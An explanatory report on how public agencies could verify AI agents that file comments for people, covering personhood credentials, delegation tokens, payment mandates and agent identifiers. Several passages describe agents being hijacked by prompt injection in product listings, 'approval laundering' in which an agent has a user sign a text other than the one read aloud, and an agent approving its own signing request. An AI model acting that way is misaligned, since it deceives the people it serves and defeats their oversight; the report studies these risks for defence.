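In 2024 Adler and colleagues based their case for personhood credentials on AI's inability to pass for a person offline or break advanced cryptography. Neither limit is certain to last, so an issuer needs a way to replace its algorithms and issue new credentials.

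### One code per person on each docket

The proof so far shows that a comment comes from somebody with a credential, but the agency can't tell whether two comments come from the same somebody. To make that possible, the phone combines Maria's secret with the docket's name:

code = F(secret, docket)

F works much like a hash function, so the same secret and docket always give the same code, while codes for different dockets look unrelated. Cryptographers call such a code a nullifier. *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?* (2025), by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, describes the same construction for logging in to apps. The phone must also prove, again in zero knowledge, that the code comes from a secret behind a key on the issuer's list. Otherwise anyone could send a random string and claim to be a new person.

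Suppose Maria has three agents comment on the clean-air rule, and one of them later comments on a water permit. The codes in this table are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Agent | Docket | Code | Effect on the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Clean-air rule | 7K2F | Adds one person |
| B | Clean-air rule | 7K2F | None |
| C | Clean-air rule | 7K2F | None |
| A | Water permit | M9QX | Adds one person to this docket |

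The agency can still read all three clean-air comments and answer any good argument in them, but it counts them as coming from one supporter. Someone who compares the two dockets cannot tell from the codes that the same woman commented on both. For the same reason, the agency cannot count how many different residents commented across all its dockets in a year.

The secret has to stay on Maria's phone, because an agent that held it could speak for her on every docket. The agent can instead send the phone the docket's name and get back a code and a proof. The proof should also cover the hash of the comment, so that nobody can copy Maria's code and proof onto a different text.

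If the agency used a new docket name for each hearing on the same rule, Maria could be counted again at each hearing. If it used one name for all its proceedings, her code would link years of comments into a profile. Buterin expects commercial apps to move towards this kind of permanent identifier because it suits their business interests. World ID, a personhood system that scans people's irises, can prevent such linking by adding a session identifier to the calculation, so that separate actions in the same app get unrelated codes.

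Codes don't hide anything else about a comment. Buterin notes that 33 bits of information are enough to identify one person in the world, since 2^33 is about 8.6 billion, and that AI makes it easy to match people's word choice and posting times across platforms. If Maria mentions her asthma and the refinery across the street, she has nearly identified herself. A code also doesn't prove that the name typed above the text is the commenter's own. A firm with one real credential could still put her neighbour's name on one comment, but it would need 20,000 credentials to do this for 20,000 residents.

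### Several issuers, lost phones and rented credentials

If the agency accepts several issuers, Maria can hold a credential from each, with a different secret and therefore a different code. In Porcelli's formula, if issuer *i* allows each person *k*ᵢ appearances on a site in a given period, one person can appear at most Σ*k*ᵢ times. With three issuers that each allow one, 20,000 codes could represent as few as 6,667 people.

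Adler and colleagues accept that one person may get credentials from several issuers, because with only one issuer, anyone who distrusted it would have to use it anyway or go without. They also argue that three credentials per person do far less damage than a hundred. A service can reduce the duplication by accepting issuers whose members don't overlap, such as states that each enrol only their own residents. Issuers that rely on the same identity card could also check with one another whether an applicant has already used hers. An agency that wants a rough idea of public opinion could probably tolerate some double counting, but an office validating a petition could not.

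A lost phone causes a similar error. If Maria gets a new credential with a new secret while the docket is open, she gets a second code. The issuer won't know which key to cancel if it deliberately kept no link between her passport and her key. Adler and colleagues suggest short expiry dates, so that a lost or stolen credential soon stops working. But renewal would have to preserve the secret, or everyone whose credential expired during the comment period could be counted twice.

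Renting is more serious because the credential's owner cooperates. Idena, a small blockchain project, had its members take tests at the same time to prove that they were human, which meets Douceur's condition about coordination. The tests did not stop members from handing over their keys. Ohlhaver and colleagues, cited by Porcelli, found that many members had ended up in hidden pools. At best, the people running most of these pools paid members for access to their keys, and by May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of the accounts.

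Porcelli also cites a study of a marketplace where AI agents offer human workers paid tasks, including credential fraud and bypassing authentication, at a median of $25. At that price, 20,000 codes would cost $500,000, while paying workers to solve 20,000 CAPTCHAs costs $20 to $60. This would deter many campaigns, though perhaps not an industry with a lot to lose. The real price might be much lower, because a resident who never meant to comment on the clean-air rule loses nothing by selling her place on that docket.

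No cryptographic check can distinguish a credential that its owner rented out from one she lent to her own agent. Researchers have proposed ways to make renting riskier. In one, a renter who uses the owner's token can also steal her underlying secret. Another reveals the owner's identity after too many uses in one place. Neither is part of a standard, and the second would not expose an owner who rents out her credential only once per docket.

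### Coercion and the power of issuers

A credential also can't show that Maria acted freely. Buterin's main worry is that someone will force people to hand over their secrets. He points out that the US government has begun requiring visa applicants to make their social media accounts public, and that employers could demand similar access. If agencies publish the codes beside the comments, anyone with Maria's secret can use the formula to compute her code for every docket and find all her comments. Agencies could keep the codes confidential, but then outsiders could not check the count.

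Buterin mentions a remedy in which the user's device and the service compute the code together, so she can't prove which code is hers without the service's help. He concedes this makes coercion harder but does not prevent it. It would not protect her from an employer who stands beside her while she submits a comment.

A dishonest issuer can invent people. If a hostile intelligence agency printed millions of identities, as Buterin imagines, their codes would pass all the checks made by the public agency running the process. Adler and colleagues recommend outside audits. Having issuers publish the number of valid keys would also help, since 30 million keys in a state of 20 million people would reveal the fraud.

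How much an issuer can learn about people depends on the design. Porcelli's proposal uses blind signatures, which the cryptographer David Chaum devised for digital payments. Maria's phone disguises a random token, the issuer signs it without seeing it, and the phone removes the disguise. When she later uses the token at a website, the issuer cannot recognize it. But if she collects a token at 9:02 and somebody uses one at 9:03, the issuer and the website can reasonably guess that it is hers, so phones should collect tokens well in advance. An issuer could also mark people by signing each person's tokens with a different key. To prevent this, phones in Porcelli's design accept only the key that the issuer has published for everyone.

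These measures hide where Maria uses her tokens, but a state that runs the issuer can still see that she has some and how often she collects them. It could also refuse to give her more. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that hostile governments might suppress dissent by limiting access to credentials.

Cancelling a credential can reveal information about its holder. *A Risk Assessment Framework for Digital Identification Systems* (2025) gives the example of a revoked driving licence, which may suggest a drink-driving offence.

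### World's "human-backed" agents

World, formerly Worldcoin, has built the best-known system that extends proof of personhood to AI agents. The company, which Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, runs World ID and has offered cryptocurrency to people who let it scan their irises. It reported 6 million sign-ups in July 2024, and World ID passed 10 million users in mid-2025. Snow (2026) reports in *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents* that World ID had 18 million users by March 2026 and that the company has faced regulatory scrutiny on three continents.

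That month World launched AgentKit, a set of tools that lets a verified person delegate her World ID to AI agents. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* explains that such an agent can prove that a unique human stands behind it. Morano (2026) reports in *World and Coinbase Launch AgentKit to Verify Humans Behind AI Agents* that one person can run many agents, and a website can detect that they all trace back to the same human. Maria's three agents followed this rule on the clean-air docket.

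By June, World had released AgentKit more widely, with support for agents such as Claude Code and Codex. To set it up, a user connects her proof of personhood, generates an API key and links the agent, according to the cryptocurrency news site Unchained. An API key works much like a password for software, so anyone who copied hers could presumably pass as her agent until she cancelled it.

The 18 million are people, not agents, and make up only about 0.2% of the world's population. A public agency that accepted only World ID would therefore turn nearly everyone away. World has been trying to broaden its appeal. In April it announced that it was making its protocol open source and offering sign-in options without biometrics, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026).

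Other designers want to know who the person is. A draft posted in August 2026 at the IETF, the internet's main standards body, proposes a record showing that an identified person, verified as live and present, is at the start of an agent's chain of delegation. The draft is an individual contributor's proposal, not a standard. Such a record might suit a benefits office, but for public comments it would have the same drawback as the government login.

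### Verification and anonymous participation

In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a proposed school tax in Westerville, Ohio. Some did not carry her name, and the state's elections commission fined her $100 under a law that required a name and address on campaign literature. The US Supreme Court struck the law down in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), describing anonymous pamphleteering as "an honorable tradition of advocacy and of dissent". Ohio had argued that the law helped prevent fraud, but the Court replied that other Ohio laws already dealt with false statements and that this one also covered true leaflets.

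The decision is a strong argument against making people give their names before they can speak on a public question. It doesn't settle whether an agency may ask for a credential that conceals the name, and it doesn't address how an agency should count anonymous supporters. The Court has been more willing to allow disclosure when a signature has legal effect. In *Doe v. Reed* (2010), a case about referendum petitions in Washington State, it held that making signers' names public does not generally violate the First Amendment, partly because disclosure helps the state detect invalid signatures.

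The best argument for verification is that without it, a few people can drown out everyone else. Adler and colleagues want governments to promote personhood credentials in public comment processes. A credential that gave its holder one code per docket would have let the FCC count the student who flooded its net neutrality docket only once per issuer, without revealing who he was.

But people have to believe that the system hides their names, and few can check the cryptography themselves. Adler and colleagues admit that some people may stay silent for fear that someone will link their online speech to them. They also leave open the legal question of whether a service that is barred from demanding government ID should be allowed to demand a government-issued personhood credential.

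Buterin argues against any strict limit of one identity per person, because people often protect themselves by keeping a second account. He would instead make each extra identity cost more than the last. Someone with ten times the resources of an ordinary user can buy ten times the votes, and each vote is also worth ten times as much to them because they have more at stake. Their total gain is a hundred times greater, so Buterin concludes that *N* identities should cost about *N*². In practice he favours "pluralistic identity", in which many kinds of ID coexist, none comes close to being universal, and each additional one takes more effort to get.

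This makes sense for a social network where people keep the same account for years. It would not work for a petition, and it seems less necessary for public comments. Maria loses little by being counted only once on the clean-air rule if her code for the next docket is unrelated to her code for this one.

An agency could accept and read every comment, with or without a credential, and use codes only when it reports how many people took each side. Anonymous critics and people without the identity documents to enrol could still point out a mistake in the emissions formula. But they would be missing from the totals, and officials might come to treat unverified comments as less credible, a risk that Adler and colleagues also recognize.

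## Recording what a person has delegated

A personhood credential doesn't show whether its holder asked an agent to send a comment. Showing this requires a record of what the holder delegated. The quickest way for Maria to put an agent to work is to give it her password, but doing so creates no such record.

When an agent uses Maria's own login, engineers call it impersonation, even if she has agreed to it. With delegation, the agent has its own identity, and the agency can see both the agent and the person it acts for. The difference matters most when something goes wrong. If an agency notices a faulty agent using Maria's login, it can stop the agent only by locking her out as well. If the agent sends a comment she never wanted, she has no way to show that she did not write it.

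South (2025) warned in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a report for the OpenID standards body, that agents often impersonate their users, so that their actions can't be told apart from the users' own. Agents that operate a web browser, such as one that fills in the comment form in Maria's open browser, also bypass the authorization controls built into programming interfaces.

### The "sub" and "act" fields

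The usual tool for delegation online is OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets a calendar app read someone's flight bookings without her airline password. Once the user agrees, an authorization server issues the app an access token, which works only for certain purposes and for a limited time. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (engineers know it as RFC 8693), define an extension that can name two parties in one token. Maria's agent sends the server a token that represents her and another that represents itself. The server returns a combined token, which in simplified form might read:

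```
sub:     maria
act:
   sub:  comment-agent-17
scope:   submit-comment
exp:     18 December 2026, 17:00
```

The "sub" (subject) field names the person whose rights are being used, and the "act" (actor) field names whoever is using them. If the agent sends only Maria's token, the server cannot record a delegation, and the new token names only Maria. An optional "may_act" field identifies in advance who may represent her, so the server can reject other agents.

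These fields describe a delegation without proving it. *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the authorization server fills in "act" by itself. The standard lets each deployment decide whom to trust. To an agency with no reason to trust the server, "sub: maria" is no better evidence than a name typed into a web form. Products also fill in the fields differently. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, an internet draft by McGuinness from April 2026, proposes a common format that separates the registered software, the person who authorized it and the actor now using that person's authority.

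### Three tokens for one comment

The framework of South and colleagues adds what OAuth lacks, a statement that the person signs herself. It works in four steps.

1. Maria logs in to an OpenID provider, a service such as Google that confirms users' identities to other websites, and registers her agent there. An AI company could handle the registration automatically when she creates an assistant.
2. The provider issues a user ID token, which describes Maria, and an agent ID token, which describes the agent. Maria then signs a delegation token. It contains the scope, an expiry time and a hash of each of the other two tokens.
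3. The agent presents the tokens along with the comment.
4. The agency checks the provider's signatures and Maria's, recomputes the hashes, and confirms that the delegation is still valid and covers this act.

The hashes keep anyone from mixing tokens. If a firm attached its own agent's ID token to Maria's delegation, the hash would not match. A firm that copied all three tokens would still have to prove that it held the agent's private key, if the agency asked for proof.

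An ordinary OpenID login does not give the user a signing key. Maria would need one, perhaps on her phone, and somebody would have to vouch that it was hers. If the AI company kept the key and signed for her, the agency would be relying on the company's word that she had agreed.

South and colleagues also describe a version built on verifiable credentials. Maria's phone would hold credentials from issuers the agency trusts, and she would issue the delegation to her agent as another credential. The agency could check the signatures without going through a central provider each time. This is an advantage for public comments, because an OpenID provider can track which services a user's agents deal with, and a technology company has no need to know which proposed rules Maria comments on. However, verifiable credentials have weaker support for renewing tokens, revoking them and restricting them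 to one recipient. South and colleagues expect a mixture of the two systems to be the most practical.

They also suggest combining delegation with personhood credentials. The delegation token could then contain Maria's code for the docket instead of her name. She would have to sign with a new key on each docket, because reusing a key would link her comments across dockets.

### A sample token for Maria's comment

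No standard vocabulary exists yet for delegating a public comment. A token for Maria's might contain the following, with invented values:

```
principal:      user ID token, hash 9c41e7
agent:          agent ID token, hash e07b52
docket:         clean-air rule
permitted act:  submit a comment
submissions:    1
expires:        18 December 2026, 17:00
revocation:     status list 12, entry 5127
signature:      made with Maria's key
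```

The revocation line gives the address where the agency can check whether Maria has withdrawn her permission. Whether the token would legally bind her is a separate question. Suppose she supports the rule.

| What the agent tries to do | Result | Deciding line |
|---|---|---|
| Submit a comment supporting the rule on 10 December | Allowed | All lines match |
| Submit another one the next day | Blocked | Submissions |
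| Comment on a water permit | Blocked | Docket |
| Request Maria's own file from the agency | Blocked | Permitted act |
| Submit its first comment on 19 December | Blocked | Expiry |
| Submit after Maria withdraws her permission | Blocked | Revocation |
| Submit a comment opposing the rule | Allowed | No line covers this |

The last row shows a serious gap. The token limits where, when and how often the agent may speak for Maria, but not what it may say.

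To enforce the limit on submissions, the agency has to keep a list of the tokens it has accepted. Maria could still sign two tokens for two agents, so an agency that counts supporters would also need the per-docket code to catch that.

### Standing permission and approval of an exact text

Maria could give her agent much more freedom than this, or much less. She might say "comment for me on air quality" and let the agent choose the dockets and the arguments. Or she might listen to the finished comment and sign its hash, which would add one line to the token. The agency would then reject any other text.

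"Air quality" is a vague limit. It clearly covers the clean-air rule, but it may or may not cover a highway extension or a ban on wood stoves. South and colleagues conclude that natural language is too imprecise to enforce permissions by itself. They propose having a language model translate the instruction into a structured list of permissions, which the user corrects and approves. They admit that users may miss errors in the translation and an attacker might manipulate the model into writing a broader list.

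The method suits things that a program can list, such as files, websites or dockets. Maria could remove the highway docket from a list in a few seconds. But the agency wants to know her opinion of each docket, which a list cannot capture.

| What Maria signs | What the agency can establish | Whose view the comment expresses |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the agent uses her password | Somebody had access to her account | Unknown |
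| "Comment for me on air quality" | She let this agent speak on the subject | The agent's estimate of her view |
| "Support the clean-air rule" | She took this side | Her position, with the agent's reasons |
| The hash of the finished text | Her key approved these words | Hers, if she read or heard the text and meant it |

A standing permission does little harm when the agency only weighs a technical argument. If the agency reports how many residents support the rule, each resident counted should at least have chosen a side. Maria needs to approve the exact words of any testimony about her own breathing.

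An agent with a standing permission could file a comment in Maria's name expressing a view she has not yet formed. That is a reason to discount such permissions, even though people often delegate their political voice in other ways. A member of an environmental group, for example, lets the group comment on rules she has never heard of. But the group comments under its own name, and an agency that counts letters does not count the group's letter as one from each member.

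### Signed payment mandates as a precedent

Designers of online payment systems have already had to handle both kinds of permission. Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) to let AI agents buy things for people. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, has since taken in the protocol and a related system from Mastercard, according to Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer.

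AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* relies on mandates, which are signed records of what the user has authorized. When the user is present, she sees the final order and signs a "closed" mandate containing its hash. When she will be absent, she signs an "open" mandate containing the agent's public key and constraints such as a price range or a list of approved sellers. The agent later signs a closed mandate for a specific purchase, and the seller checks that purchase against her constraints.

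The user must consent on what AP2 calls a trusted surface, which has to run ordinary deterministic software and not a language model. Maria needs this protection more than most people because her agent reads her comments back to her. A faulty or hijacked agent could read out one text and have her sign the hash of another. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research on this problem, known as "approval laundering", in which the action a user approves differs from the one the agent carries out. It would be safer for the phone's built-in screen reader to read the comment aloud and for the phone to compute the hash from the same text.

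Closed mandates suit public comments well, since a hash works the same way for a letter as for a shopping cart. Open mandates are a poor fit because a program can check that a price is below $120 but can't reliably check that Maria would accept an argument.

Aviv (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, found no complete public deployment of AP2 to examine, built a test system instead, and catalogued 48 threats. AP2's mandates protect the details of a purchase after somebody signs them, but not the messages and web pages that shaped the agent's choice.

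*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) tests attacks at that earlier stage, assuming an honest user and a dishonest seller who controls only the text of product listings. Some of the attacks used prompt injection, in which an agent treats text it reads as an instruction. With the Gemini models that AP2's sample agents use by default, the injected text made the agent fetch another user's payment details in 90% of trials. In 56%, the agent put together a cart that did not match what the user had seen.

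Another attack used no instruction, only a single factual claim about stock or a product's lineage, and it led the agent to pick a more expensive item 73.3% of the time. Software can detect the first two attacks by comparing records, and the defence Louck and colleagues designed blocked them with no false alarms. Comparing records can't detect this third attack, because the agent has bought a real item at its listed price. Their only remedy for it is to ask the user to confirm spending that she had not authorized. Under the same attack, one model from another company picked the more expensive item just 1.2% of the time, so better training seems to help.

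Something similar could easily happen to a comment. Suppose a campaign website falsely claims that the clean-air rule would ban the gas heaters people already own. Maria's agent, which has standing permission to protect her interests, reads the page and files an objection. Every signature is valid, and the comment is within the scope of her permission. If she had signed a position, the agent could not have switched sides without breaching its instructions. If she had to approve the text, she would at least learn that it opposed the rule, though she might believe the false claim herself. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* makes the general point about approvals that an action may not contain the information a person needs to judge it.

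Louck and colleagues also found a simpler problem in AP2's sample code. The agent that handles purchases while the user is present leaves out the constraints, and the software treats an empty list of constraints as satisfied. An agency should instead reject a token with no docket line, so that omitting the line doesn't allow the agent to comment on every docket.

### When one agent hires another

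Maria's agent might hire an agent that specializes in air regulation for part of the job, and that agent might in turn hire a filing service. Each should receive only the authority it needs.

| Who holds the permission | What it may do | Expires | May it hire others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria's agent | Read the docket, draft, submit one comment | 18 December | Yes, up to two steps |
| Specialist agent | Draft, submit one comment | 15 December | Yes, one step |
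| Filing service | Submit the text with hash 51ad08 | 14 December | No |

When one party delegates to a second, and the second to a third, the second may perform only acts that the first may perform, and the third only acts that the second may perform. No permission may outlast the one it came from. Engineers call this narrowing "attenuation".

OAuth token exchange can record such a chain by nesting one "act" field inside another. But the agency must base its decision on the current actor, not on earlier ones, which the standard treats as "informational only". *Bounded Agents* (2026) stresses that recording a chain does not narrow the authority passed along it. The nested fields would show that the specialist hired the filing service, but not that it restricted the service to one text.

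Several proposals from 2026 try to enforce the narrowing of permissions. In *AIP* (2026), each agent adds a signed block to the token, naming the next agent and the purpose. Verification fails if a block widens any permission. The person or system at the start of the chain also sets its maximum length, which *Overlaying Governance* (2026) expresses as a number *K*, where zero forbids further delegation and one allows a single step. *InterSAGE* (2026) computes each narrowing as the overlap of two sets, so the recipient does not have to interpret a policy written in a special language.

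The draft by Liu and colleagues would add a signed record of every step to OAuth tokens. No step may have a broader scope than the one before it. The authorization server can also pause the process and ask the user for consent, for example when an agent tries to delegate to another agent that is new to her. The draft covers only simple chains, not ones that branch and rejoin, and it lapses on 8 December 2026 unless it is renewed. The agents sign what they pass to one another, but Maria's original consent appears at most as a reference to a record stored elsewhere, in a format that each deployment chooses. An agency that cannot open that record has no proof that Maria started the chain.

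Perfectly narrowing each delegation's scope still does not settle who may use a right that works only once. If Maria's agent gives two specialists its right to make a single submission, neither has a wider scope than it should, and all the signatures are valid. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) points out that the tokens alone cannot determine which specialist may submit.

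A limit on comments to one docket is easier to enforce than a shopping budget, because every comment goes to the same agency. If each token in the chain included the ID number of Maria's original token, the agency could accept the first comment and refuse the next. A permission to send "three comments this year, to any agency" would require all the agencies to share a tally.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources and named two main unresolved gaps, limits on combined actions and permission checks at the moment an agent acts. It found few documented deployments in which a person could reliably trace, limit and later contest an agent's actions. The current version of AP2 does not cover delegation between agents. For now, an agency could reasonably accept comments only from an agent that Maria herself has named,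 and let that agent get help with the drafting.

### Approval without attention

Approving an exact text protects Maria only if she pays attention to it. The best evidence on whether people do comes from software developers, who may approve an agent's actions dozens of times a day, and it is discouraging. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts.

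Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers do coding work, and partway through each session it replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less at stake than someone whose name will appear on a public comment.

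People may review comments more carefully than they review an agent's commands. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, perhaps because a plan gives them something to judge, or perhaps because plans need changing more often. A letter that Maria signs once a month seems more like a plan than like the fiftieth command someone approves in an afternoon, but that would change if her agent asked her to approve ten letters a day.

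Setting rules in advance can protect people less than reviewing each action. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without software backgrounds as they supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group reviewed each action individually. Another wrote standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for matters such as spending money and sending messages. The standing rules blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach.

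Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions themselves. They approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under the rules. The two designs differed in several ways, so the study cannot isolate the reason. It suggests that people are reluctant to commit themselves in advance, even when a system prompts them to.

An agent should not infer a standing permission from past approvals. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) screened 16 users of AI agents for a small study. Thirteen admitted to choosing "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three read the prompts carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to finish a job. If Maria has approved four comments on air quality, her agent still has to ask about the fifth.

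### Withdrawing permission

If Maria changes her mind, she can revoke her token, but this works only if the agency checks the list of revoked tokens. The revocation must also apply to any tokens that other agents have obtained in the meantime. Under RFC 8693, exchanging a token does not tie the new one closely to the old one, and the standard has no general way to pass a revocation along. Suppose the filing service exchanges its token at 9:00 for one that lasts an hour, and Maria revokes her permission at 9:05. An agency that checks only the new token's expiry time will still accept a comment until 10:00.

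Short token lifetimes reduce the delay. The standard's examples include one token that lasts an hour and another that lasts a minute. *AGENTCAP* (2026) describes a stricter system that checks for revocation at every step in the chain and never relies on an earlier result. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company ChainIT, would accept a recent copy of the status list for low-risk payments and require a live check for risky ones. A live check reduces privacy, because whoever runs the list can see that the air agency is asking about Maria's token. The agency can avoid this by downloading the whole list.

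A user may also withdraw her approval before a delayed action takes place. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a message that is still in a queue when this happens. An agent that drafts Maria's comment on Monday and sends it on Friday should check again on Friday that it has her approval.

A docket usually stays open for weeks, so an agency has more time than a shop to check tokens, and can check each one again when the comment period closes. It would first have to decide how to treat a comment whose token was revoked after filing. The person who revoked it may only want the agent to stop sending comments, or may want to withdraw one it has already filed. A list that records only "revoked" doesn't show which, so people need a separate way to withdraw a comment.

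### One-click consent

Delegation tokens would prevent the crudest abuse seen in past campaigns, because a public-affairs firm that has only a person's name and address cannot sign with that person's key. The firm would therefore have a strong reason to collect real signatures as cheaply as possible.

Suppose the firm sends half a million people a text message that reads "Keep energy affordable. Tap to add your voice." One tap opens the phone's signing screen, and a second signs a permission for the firm's agent to "submit comments on energy costs" until the end of next year. For each signer, the agent then writes a different letter opposing the clean-air rule. Every signer is a real person, and every token is valid and broad enough to cover the letter. The firm could even produce the kind of consent log that would have helped settle the dispute in Southern California. Yet some of the signers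 may support the rule, and others may never have heard of it.

A valid signature shows that somebody used a key, but not that the key's owner understood what she was signing. It may not even show that she approved the request herself. If Maria's agent can operate her phone, it could approve its own request unless the signing screen requires something the agent cannot supply, such as her fingerprint.

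Agencies have never tested whether commenters understand what they send. Many people sign preprinted postcards without reading them, and it would be unfair to hold Maria, who listened to her whole comment, to a higher standard. But people can read a postcard's text before they sign it, while the firm's permission covers letters that nobody had written when people signed.

An agency could therefore treat a campaign letter as an ordinary form letter if each person signed its exact text. If people signed only an open-ended permission, the agency could read the letters as the firm's own argument and not count the signers as opponents. When a person signs, the phone, not the campaign, should display the name of the docket and the full comment, with a plain statement such as "You are opposing this rule." The agency could then send each signer a receipt with a way to withdraw. Some opponents of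 the rule would give up before the last screen, so the count would miss them.

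## Identifying the agent, and what platforms do with the answer

A delegation token names the agent that may act for Maria. The agent identifier may refer to the company that runs the service, the model that writes the words, the software release, or the one running copy that has discussed the clean-air rule with her. Which one it refers to determines what the air agency can do when something goes wrong.

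### What an identifier can name

Suppose 1,000 comments reach the clean-air docket without their final paragraphs. They all came through an assistant from one company, here called Harbor, which had installed a faulty update the night before.

| The identifier names | Invented example | What the agency can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The company running the agent | Harbor | Report the fault and ask for an explanation |
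| The model | M4 | Check whether other companies' products that use M4 have the same fault |
| The software version | Harbor 8.2 | Set aside every comment that this version sent |
| The running instance | Harbor 8.2, no. 5f31 | Ask Harbor to stop that copy or contact its user |

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, propose an ID for each instance, which they define as a user together with a history of interaction, or roughly one chat session. They compare it to an aircraft's tail number, which leads to the maintenance history of one particular plane, whereas "Boeing 747" describes a whole class. Their basic identifier has one part for the system and one for the instance, and it comes with information such as the system's documentation and a record of past incidents.

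To trace a fault, the agency needs the operator's verified name and an instance number that the operator can look up. Harbor's records should supply the model and version. If comments also state the version, the agency can set aside the damaged ones without waiting for Harbor to reply. The model's name alone is of little use, because many products may share a model and the fault may lie in Harbor's code.

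The instance number can be what South and colleagues call a local identifier, which is meaningful only within one provider's system. A global identifier works anywhere on the internet, and the provider can map it to the local one.

Chan and colleagues describe an agent that malfunctions and sends spam and malformed requests to many websites. Each site could block the agent's access key or network address, but the agent could continue on other sites. If the sites all report the same ID, the operator can find the agent and shut it down. Chan and colleagues concede that an operator might ignore the reports.

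It is not always obvious where one instance ends and another begins. Chan and colleagues suggest that a saved session should keep its ID when the user reopens it, so Maria's agent would have the same ID on Friday as when it drafted her comment on Monday. If she had it regenerate the draft, the new version would count as a new instance linked to the old one. Agents would be linked in the same way to any agents they create, so the air agency could trace a comment from a filing service back to the agent that hired it. But a user can break these links by copying an old conversation into a new chat.

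An ID also has to be hard to forge. If Harbor signs each ID together with the comment it accompanies, nobody else can make up a Harbor ID or attach a genuine one to another agent's comment. The information behind the ID may still be wrong. Chan and colleagues note that, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document describing the system.

### How much an identifier should reveal

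Identifiers could also name people. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), another paper that Chan led, describes identifiers that would link an action to the agent and to its user, developer and deployer. *AICID* (2026) presents a prototype registry for AI systems that contribute to scientific papers. Each record should contain at least a permanent number, the agent's name and type, its base model and version, the human operator, and links to its published work. This seems reasonable for science, where authors sign their papers. But the minimum record does not include a public key, so it would not by itself stop another agent from using the same number.

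A public record of this kind would harm Maria. Her personhood credential gives her a different code on each docket so that nobody can link her comments. If her agent shows the same ID on the clean-air rule and the water permit, anyone can link her comments on the two. Chan and colleagues compare this risk to that of cookies, the small files that let websites track visitors. They also warn that political actors could use IDs to find particular agents and try to influence how the agents' users vote.

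The agency could avoid most of this by asking for a new instance number on each docket and keeping it out of the public file. Harbor would still need to know which account each number belongs to so that it could trace a fault to one user's agent, and a hacker or an overreaching government could obtain that link from Harbor. For ordinary comments, the operator's name and the software version may be enough. A benefits office has a better reason to ask for the instance number, since it already knows the applicant's name and a mistake can cost her money.

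### NIST's project and its focus on enterprises

In the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) set out NIST's plans for a demonstration project on agent identity. They ask what information is essential to an agent's identity, and whether that identity should be permanent or last only for one task. They also ask how to issue and revoke an agent's keys, how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how to tie its actions to a human's authorization so that nobody can later deny them. The paper was open for public comment from 5 February to 2 April 2026.

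The air agency would want answers to all of these. But the project will focus on enterprises, where "greater control and visibility can be maintained" over agents and the systems they use. The suggested cases are agents that help office staff, analyse security information, or develop and deploy software. The first phase will not cover outside agents from untrusted sources, though Booth and colleagues write that later phases could cover public-facing agents or those of individuals.

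The paper drew more than 600 formal responses. One of its authors, Galluzzo (2026), promised to explain in a conference session what NIST had learned from them. The session, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, is listed for an identity conference on 10 November, and the demonstration is still described there as a "planned" project.

The first phase excludes outside agents like Maria's. Inside a company, one organization employs the user, registers the agent, runs the systems it works on and can cancel its access. NIST is considering several standards, including one that creates and removes identities across many systems at once, which is useful when an employee leaves. No organization plays this role for Maria and the air agency. She chose Harbor herself, the agency has no contract with Harbor, and no administrator can confirm that the agent is hers. The first phase will therefore not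 settle which operators a public agency should trust, or what Maria can do if the agency wrongly rejects her agent.

### Signed web requests

Websites already try to recognize automated visitors, mostly with weak methods. Every browser sends a user-agent string, a line of text that names the software, but a program can put any name there. Sites also keep lists of network addresses that well-known bots use. A working group at the IETF is designing a replacement that uses digital signatures. Its charter, on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth* page, covers search engines, web archives, AI training and "AI agents retrieving or interacting with content on behalf of end users". An earlier proposal left out most uses of agents because they were "more uncertain and complex".

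The IETF's *DRAFT Charter* suggested two technical documents as a starting point. In outline, their method has three steps.

1. **Publishing a key.** Harbor puts its public key in a file at a standard address on its own website.
2. **Signing.** When Harbor's agent opens the agency's comment page, the software adds a signature to the request, along with the location of the key file.
3. **Verifying.** The agency's server fetches the file, or uses a saved copy, and checks the signature against the public key. It also checks that the signature has not expired.

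The added information might look like this, in simplified form and with invented values:

```
signer's key file:  agents.harbor.example
signed for:         comments.airagency.example
created:            10 December 2026, 14:00:00
expires:            10 December 2026, 14:01:00
key:                p7Qx
signature:          made with Harbor's private key
```

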